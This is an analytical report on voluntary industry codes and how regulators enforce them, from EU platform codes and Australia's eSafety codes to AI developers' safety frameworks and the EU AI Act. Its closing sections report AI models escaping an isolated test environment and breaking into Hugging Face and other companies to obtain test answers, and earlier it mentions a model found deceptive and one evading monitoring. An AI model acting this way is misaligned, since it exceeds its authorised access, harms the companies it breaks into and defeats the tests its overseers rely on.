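Signatories could choose which measures to accept and could leave at any time. Elon Musk withdrew Twitter, now X, from the disinformation code in May 2023, as Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* reports. The company was still bound by the DSA and remained a party to the hate speech code. Meta similarly accepted one of the EU's two AI codes and rejected the other.

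### What recognition under the DSA changed

The Commission and the board of national regulators recognised a revised hate speech code under the DSA in January 2025. They recognised the disinformation code on 13 February, with effect from 1 July. Its signatories had asked for the assessment in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

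The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. Following a recognised code can now count as one of those steps. Independent auditors must check every year whether these companies keep their commitments. If the auditors find a problem, the company has a month to act on their recommendations and must tell the Commission what it has done.

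Companies can still decline to sign, or commit to only some of the measures. But they may have to show that their alternatives work equally well, and refusing without a good explanation can count against them. The AI Act's code has a similar status. The audits don't cover smaller signatories, which include five of the twelve services in the hate speech code.

### The measures that platforms dropped

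Before recognition, the companies revised the lists of measures they would accept. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 lists for eleven services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

| Subject | Average number of measures accepted, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
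| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Where advertisements appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
| All measures | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The overall figure understates the change, because many of the remaining measures concern meetings, reports and a shared website. Without those, the average fell by 44%, from 44.5 measures to 24.8.

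Google's search engine and YouTube dropped every fact-checking measure, which Google called neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". Microsoft's LinkedIn and Bing did the same. LinkedIn argued that the measures were out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated its own risk of election misinformation as high. Meta kept nearly all of the measures for Facebook and Instagram but said it would review them, having announced that month that it would end fact-checking in the United States. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did too. That condition makes the code fragile, because TikTok is free to withdraw if Meta does.

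None of the companies kept the commitment to fund and cooperate with an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data. Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped the measures on political advertising because they no longer accepted it. Democracy Reporting International replied that a ban still needs a definition of political advertising and a way to check enforcement, since political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

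### Did legal weight make companies promise less?

The timing suggests that it did. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several commitments on helping users. It complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Vague wording makes a code easier to sign, but it becomes a risk for the company once an auditor has to judge whether it has complied. Democracy Reporting International considers the complaint weak, since the code's indicators are more precise than the general duties in the DSA that auditors already have to check.

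Other things changed at the same time. The incoming US administration was hostile to European rules on online content, and Meta was already retreating from fact-checking in the US. About a fifth of the dropped measures concerned political advertising, and Google attributed its ban on political ads in the EU to a separate regulation due to take effect in October 2025. Twitter had left the code two years before any auditor would have checked its compliance.

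Meta's services allow a small comparison within one company and political climate. WhatsApp and Messenger, which were in principle outside the DSA's scope, dropped about 9% of their measures. Facebook and Instagram, which face audits, dropped about 15%. This is consistent with audits discouraging promises, but the difference is small. The messaging services had also accepted only about 30 measures each, so they had less to drop.

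The hate speech code gained the same legal status without losing X or any other large platform. Its central promise is still to review at least half of reports within 24 hours, a target that every tested company had met in 2022. Companies have little reason to abandon a promise they expect to keep anyway. Legal status therefore probably discouraged some promises in the disinformation code, especially expensive or vague ones, but its share of the 31% cut is impossible to separate from the effect of politics.

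A platform can also carry out more measures after committing to fewer. Suppose it accepts 77 measures and carries out half of them because nobody checks, then accepts only 53 but carries out 80% because auditors are watching. The number it carries out rises from about 38 to 42. Whether something like this has happened depends on how well the companies kept their earlier promises, and Democracy Reporting International notes that they complied only partially. Dropping measures does more harm if they were the most important ones, as fact-checkers would argue they were.

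The Commission endorsed the disinformation code three weeks after it published the shorter lists. It could have withheld its endorsement until the companies promised more, but they might then have left the code, as Twitter had.

### Results since recognition

The first test under the revised hate speech code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reported that the platforms had kept their promise to review most reports within 24 hours. Only five of the twelve services received relevant reports. All five except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission warned that the results cannot be compared with earlier ones because its method is new, so the lower figures do not show a further decline.

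INACH, the network that coordinated the test, found in its report *ME 2026* that TikTok and Facebook removed relatively more of the posts that ordinary users reported, while YouTube and Instagram removed much less.

A Slovak member of the network, digiQ, found worse problems in its 2025 monitoring. Platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal posts it reported through expert channels, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. But when digiQ used the DSA channel open to everyone, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online. TikTok would easily pass a test based on speed, even though it left up most of what an experienced group considered illegal.

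Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the DSA's audits and the companies' risk assessments measure compliance with the law and don't establish whether users are safe. KPMG (2026), which sells auditing services, found that DSA audit results were steadily improving but that platforms still had difficulty with content moderation and transparency reporting.

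Platforms pay for these audits, as the factories in Gujarat did, so auditors may be too lenient. At least one auditor has nevertheless failed its client. FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running, because Pornhub still refused to check users' ages across the whole site. The first bad audit had not changed its policy. An audit puts more pressure on a platform if the Commission is prepared to act on it, and the Commission showed that it will use the DSA's penalties when it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

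Companies still supply most of the figures for the disinformation code. According to the European Commission, their reports for the second half of 2025 include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections. An auditor can check whether a company did what it reports, but the company's figures on the steps it took do not show whether fewer people saw or believed false stories.

### Australia's power to refuse a code

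Under Australia's Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, industry associations drafted codes for eight parts of the online industry. The codes deal with the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. Once the eSafety Commissioner registers a code, it binds the whole sector, including companies that refuse to sign. The Commissioner can seek injunctions and, for a continuing breach, fines of almost A$700,000 a day (eSafety 2023).

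The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, announced her decisions on the eight drafts in mid-2023. She accepted the codes for social media, app stores, hosting, internet access and equipment, and they took effect that December. She refused two others because they did not provide the "appropriate community safeguards" that the Act requires. One covered messaging, dating and gaming services, and the other covered a wide range of websites and apps, including file storage services such as Apple's iCloud. A law firm's note in Global Compliance News describes these as the two broadest categories of service, which may be partly why the drafts failed. Harter's warning about rules that cover very different businesses applies here, since a dating app and an email provider have little in common.

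Because of the refusals, the Commissioner had to draft standards for the two sectors and consult the public on them. She registered both in June 2024, and they took effect that December. The standards also cover some generative AI services and sites that distribute AI models. They make clear that companies don't have to weaken encryption, a major concern during the consultation. Companies therefore still had a chance to influence the rules after losing control of the drafting.

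The Commissioner postponed her decision on the eighth draft, for search engines, and gave the industry four weeks to revise it, according to the Communications Alliance (2023), one of the industry associations. Search companies had begun to build generative AI into their products while the associations were finishing the text, and the draft did not deal with this adequately. The new version requires search companies to reduce the risk that their AI features will produce synthetic child abuse material and the risk that searches will find existing material. The Commissioner registered it in September 2023, and it took effect in March 2024 (eSafety, *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia’s world-leading industry codes commence*).

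This unusually quick response to a change in technology was possible because the regulator could send the draft back before it took effect. That power is less useful once a code is in force and the technology changes again.

### Bargaining with a regulator that can refuse

A regulator's power to refuse a draft code gives industry a reason to offer more than it otherwise would, because the regulator may respond to a weak draft by imposing a stricter standard. The AI Act gave the Commission a similar fallback. The strength of the incentive depends on what companies expect the regulator to accept and on how long a replacement would take.

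Suppose a strong draft code would cost an industry 50 and the regulator would certainly accept it. A weaker draft would cost 30, but if the regulator refuses it, she will write a standard that costs 60. The industry does better on average with the weaker draft if the chance of acceptance is more than one in three. Now suppose that writing the standard takes an extra year, which saves the companies 10. A refusal then costs them 50, the same as the strong draft, so they lose nothing by trying the weaker one, even if the regulator is very unlikely to accept it.

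In Australia, the two standards took effect about a year after the first five codes. A regulator could reduce the advantage of such a delay by preparing a standard while the industry is still drafting, or by imposing temporary duties after a refusal. The short deadline for the search code had a similar purpose, since the companies could avoid a standard only by fixing a specific problem quickly.

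The power also has legal limits. The Commissioner must consider whether a draft provides appropriate safeguards, and she can't refuse it simply because she would have written something stricter. A well-advised industry will therefore aim just above the level it thinks she must accept. The resulting code may be weaker than a standard she would have written, but it will apply sooner, and the companies that know the technology will have done much of the work on it.

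The two sectors whose codes the Commissioner refused in 2023 succeeded with a second set, on keeping children away from unsuitable material. She registered these in September 2025, along with those for social media, app stores and equipment, according to *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). The associations may have learned from the refusals what she would accept. But the second set dealt with a different problem, so its registration doesn't prove that the threat of another refusal made the associations offer more.

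## What AI companies did with promises no regulator enforced

Australia's eSafety Commissioner could refuse an industry's code and write a standard herself. Nobody had that power over the promises AI developers made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company that broke its promises risked bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law later.

### Scoring the White House commitments

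Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. The researchers searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

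The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), while Apple met four (13%).

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of these passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
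| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 35% | Two covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Helping with major social problems | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven scored zero |

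The last row has two figures because the paper reports Palantir's score inconsistently. Its summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. Its detailed results show Palantir meeting all three indicators, which raises the average to 23%. Protecting weights is the weakest area on either figure.

The study counts silence as failure, so a company with a low score may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

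The method can also give companies too much credit, because it relies on their own documents and excludes news reports and leaks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did reject some claims, including one from Salesforce, which cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

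The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no comparable group of non-signatories and did not score the signatories' conduct before 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

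The original July 2023 wording was also narrow, covering only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments included a promise that was easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, before the AI summit in Paris, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Four more companies joined the original 16.

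Many companies missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. Nine days after it, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Of the other eight, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

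Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the earliest frameworks in 2023, before the commitments, so the commitments cannot have caused them. But more than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline may have prompted some of the later ones.

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including survey responses from five of the companies.

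| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
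| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

The two signatories without a framework scored about as well as the two companies that never signed. Nine companies are too few to estimate an effect, but signing evidently did not guarantee much. The institute campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, and its reviewers applied their own demanding standards. Because Wang and colleagues' study used a different test, the reviewers' grades can't show whether companies have improved since then.

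Even a published framework may be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

The companies don't agree on how much harm is too much either. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its framework also sets numerical limits for some test results, which makes it more precise than most. But xAI adds that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a test identifies, and it doesn't say who decides whether they do. An auditor could therefore establish that a model had exceeded a limit and still be unable to say that xAI had broken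 a promise by releasing it.

### The promise to pause

The most demanding promise in the Seoul text was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below thresholds it had set itself. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if the protections for the next level weren't ready in time.

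In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes a pause depend partly on competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

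The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the three other leading companies had also weakened their promises to pause, but credited the same frameworks with improvements in other areas.

| Company | Framework in June 2026 | Strengths | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Regular risk reports, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures | Now a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
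| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A board committee can reverse management's decisions | OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Now covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company | Effectively gone |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | More detail on threats, including loss of control | Weaker than before |

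These changes may not have broken the Seoul commitments. In AGORA's copy of the text, one clause lets signatories change their approach if they explain why, and that clause also covers the promise not to deploy. A company could therefore drop its strongest promise and still argue that it had complied.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

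Suppose two companies are each considering a three-month pause. If both pause, each loses 10 in delayed sales but gains 30 from a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt them both, so each is 20 better off. If only one pauses, it loses 40 because customers switch to its rival, and it gains only 10 in safety, so it is 30 worse off. The rival gains 10 in safety and 30 in new business, so it is 40 better off. Whatever the other does, each company does better by carrying on, so neither pauses, although both would prefer a joint pause.

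A conditional promise can solve this problem. When two companies each promise to pause only if the other does, neither can win customers by carrying on alone, and both are better off pausing. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they wanted several companies in several countries to stop under the same verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that nobody had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

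If every leading company may relax its rules when a competitor takes fewer precautions, one careless company can release all of them from their promises. Each company also judges for itself whether its competitors have been careless. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

In Anthropic's defence, an unconditional promise is worth little if a company will abandon it as soon as it becomes expensive, and admitting this in advance is at least more honest. The new policy also makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its competitors pose greater risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the risk report.

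Some of Anthropic's new, smaller promises are easier to check than the old one. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic marked the goal complete in October, after comparing the system with several months of results from the scheme. Outsiders can see what Anthropic promised and by when, although the company judged the result itself.

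Frequent revisions make such checks harder. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. An auditor checking whether the company followed its policy over a year must first establish which version applied when.

### Releases that companies held back

Companies have sometimes held back a model even though their competitors had not agreed to do the same. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

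Two months later Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, including those against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

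These decisions show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. But the delays were fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold its model back, because a model that ignores the limits of its task is a poor product. The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, though other news may have affected the price.

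Outsiders also hear about releases that companies postpone, but not about those they should have postponed. To judge whether a company's rules usually bind it, outsiders would need its test results for every model, including those it released on time.

### Letting assessors inside

Until recently, outside assessors saw little of AI companies' safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their outside testers were free to publish. OpenAI said external testing of one model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, by which time any danger to the company's own systems would already have arisen.

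In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the six to examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

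This goes well beyond the reviews in Responsible Care, where the company owned the report and decided who could read it. But the right to redact could still matter a great deal. Suppose an assessor finds that a model evaded its monitoring in 12 of 100 tests. Readers still learn that there is a problem if the company removes the method of evasion, but they may not if it removes the number. A delay can also keep readers from learning of the problem until after the model's release. Readers could judge these powers better if each report stated how much the company had removed and how long it had asked the assessors to wait.

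The assessors also lack the authority of a bank examiner, whose regulator can order a bank to change its conduct. They are more like INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectors, except that INPO is backed by a regulator that can shut down a plant. They depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes its assessors' conclusions may choose others next time.

### When law enforces a company's own promise

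A law can make a company's promise enforceable without specifying what the company must promise. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish and justify any major change to it. The law prohibits materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

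GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The promises had an effect even where companies kept them poorly, because legislators could build on the frameworks.

SB 53 also replaces the companies' differing definitions of harm with a common one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In its framework, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

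New York's RAISE Act has requirements for frameworks similar to those in California's law, but stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both laws allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so these duties fill a gap. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would also require a yearly independent audit.

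But these laws mostly let each company decide what to do about a risk. Under SB 53, a developer can still replace an inconvenient promise with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under the California and EU laws, and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with more extreme risks. Separating them is reasonable because the laws use different definitions. But companies may learn to put modest promises in the legal document and bold ones in the voluntary one, much as online platforms dropped measures from the disinformation code before auditors began to check them.

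The fines are also small compared with what a large developer could lose by delaying a model. The rule against false statements may matter more, because a finding that a company lied about safety could damage its standing with customers, investors and other regulators. But a prosecutor would first have to prove the statement was false, which is hard if the promise was vague.

Governments can also act without relying on a company's promises. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. This was much faster than enforcing a framework, but it gave companies no published standard to meet beforehand.

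### Proposals to go further

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the most advanced development. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

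Such a law would directly address the problem of the two companies that would both prefer to pause. Neither would need to trust the other's promise, because the law would bind both. But the law would work only for companies within its reach, and developers in other countries might continue.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies will support rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. A compulsory wait that slowed every company equally could also protect the leaders' position.

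How far the objection applies depends on the details of the rule. Legislators could exempt companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones, and the waiting period would then apply mainly to the leaders. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence either way, because the company may expect to profit from the rule or want protection from less careful competitors. The risk of capture is greater if the companies also write the tests and choose the evaluators.

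On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between governments on human control of AI. Britain will pursue the compact while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

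The compact could reach countries that a US law can't, but its independent checks will need more than companies' promises of access. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

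## The EU's AI code since enforcement began

The developers that promised to let Britain test their models before release could delay access without penalty. In the EU, a company that refuses to give the AI Office access to a general-purpose model has risked a fine since 2 August 2026. Most leading developers had signed the EU's code by then, so the first months of enforcement are an early test of whether AI companies keep a code better when a regulator can fine them.

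### A year of good faith

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it presumed that signatories that fell short were acting in good faith, which Bristows' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, calls an informal grace period. The Commission also asked companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, whether or not they signed the code.

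OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, dealt differently with the Commission over access to their models. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but they had not discussed access to its models. EU officials were particularly worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in a cyberattack. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting on the subject with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s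 AI Office*.

Both companies had signed the same text, so a signature alone did not determine how much a regulator could see. Regnier replied that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

### What the Commission can now do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps.

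| Article of the AI Act | Power over providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts and access to source code if necessary |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

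Detailed rules on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings.

Under Article 93, a company can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The result would be another negotiated text, but the company could not simply withdraw from it the way it can from the code.

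The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If that company could save €100 million by skipping a safety measure, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was at least one in six. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how likely the AI Office is to discover a breach and act on it.

Some lawyers doubt that the powers are enough. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market, which conflicts with Article 93. He also said that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, which is a serious problem when anyone can download the model's weights.

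Now that the good-faith year is over, the main remaining advantages of signing are that signatories face fewer questions than non-signatories and may receive a smaller fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He concludes that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

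MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which is more than had signed the code. The first round was therefore a general check, and it does not yet show whether companies that refused to sign will face closer scrutiny. In May, Christoph had recommended that the AI Office start with routine requests to all signatories instead of waiting for a problem, because gaps in compliance could otherwise become accepted practice.

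The AI Office has also opened three channels for outside reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises, another is for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and the third is for companies that build products on another company's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. The office promises confidentiality, and in the British drug industry confidentiality seems to have helped employees come forward.

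The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), saying that 38 of the office's 145 people worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If all 72 worked only on the companies that received requests, there would be about two people per company.

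In practice, fewer staff are available because they have other work. Recent amendments to the Act made the AI Office responsible for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a study by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

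A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a systemic risk. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

### What signatories say about their own compliance

Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. According to Gao, OpenAI points to its tests before release, its network of outside testers, the "system cards" that describe each model's risks, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework.

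These accounts show that the companies do the kind of work the code calls for. They don't establish that any company has kept all ten commitments in the safety chapter, which outsiders would find hard to check. The code requires independent outside evaluation in most cases, but companies send their safety reports to the AI Office, and Bristows notes that they needn't publish the standard form describing each model. The existing independent reviews, by Wang and colleagues and by Stelling and colleagues, measured something other than whether companies kept these commitments. For now, it is mostly up to the AI Office, which can demand the missing documents, to compare what companies do with the code's text.

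### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent had run on two of its models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, without some of the safeguards in its public products. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

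On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during similar tests. Cyberattacks and loss of human control are two of the four risks that the code requires developers to assess, so the drafters had events like these in mind.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping and let the evaluation run. A company can have a procedure for assessing risks and still fail to act on what it finds, which was also the weakness of the chemical industry's audits.

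### What the AI Office learned, and when

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

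The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei may not have known this, since the companies had no duty to tell Parliament.

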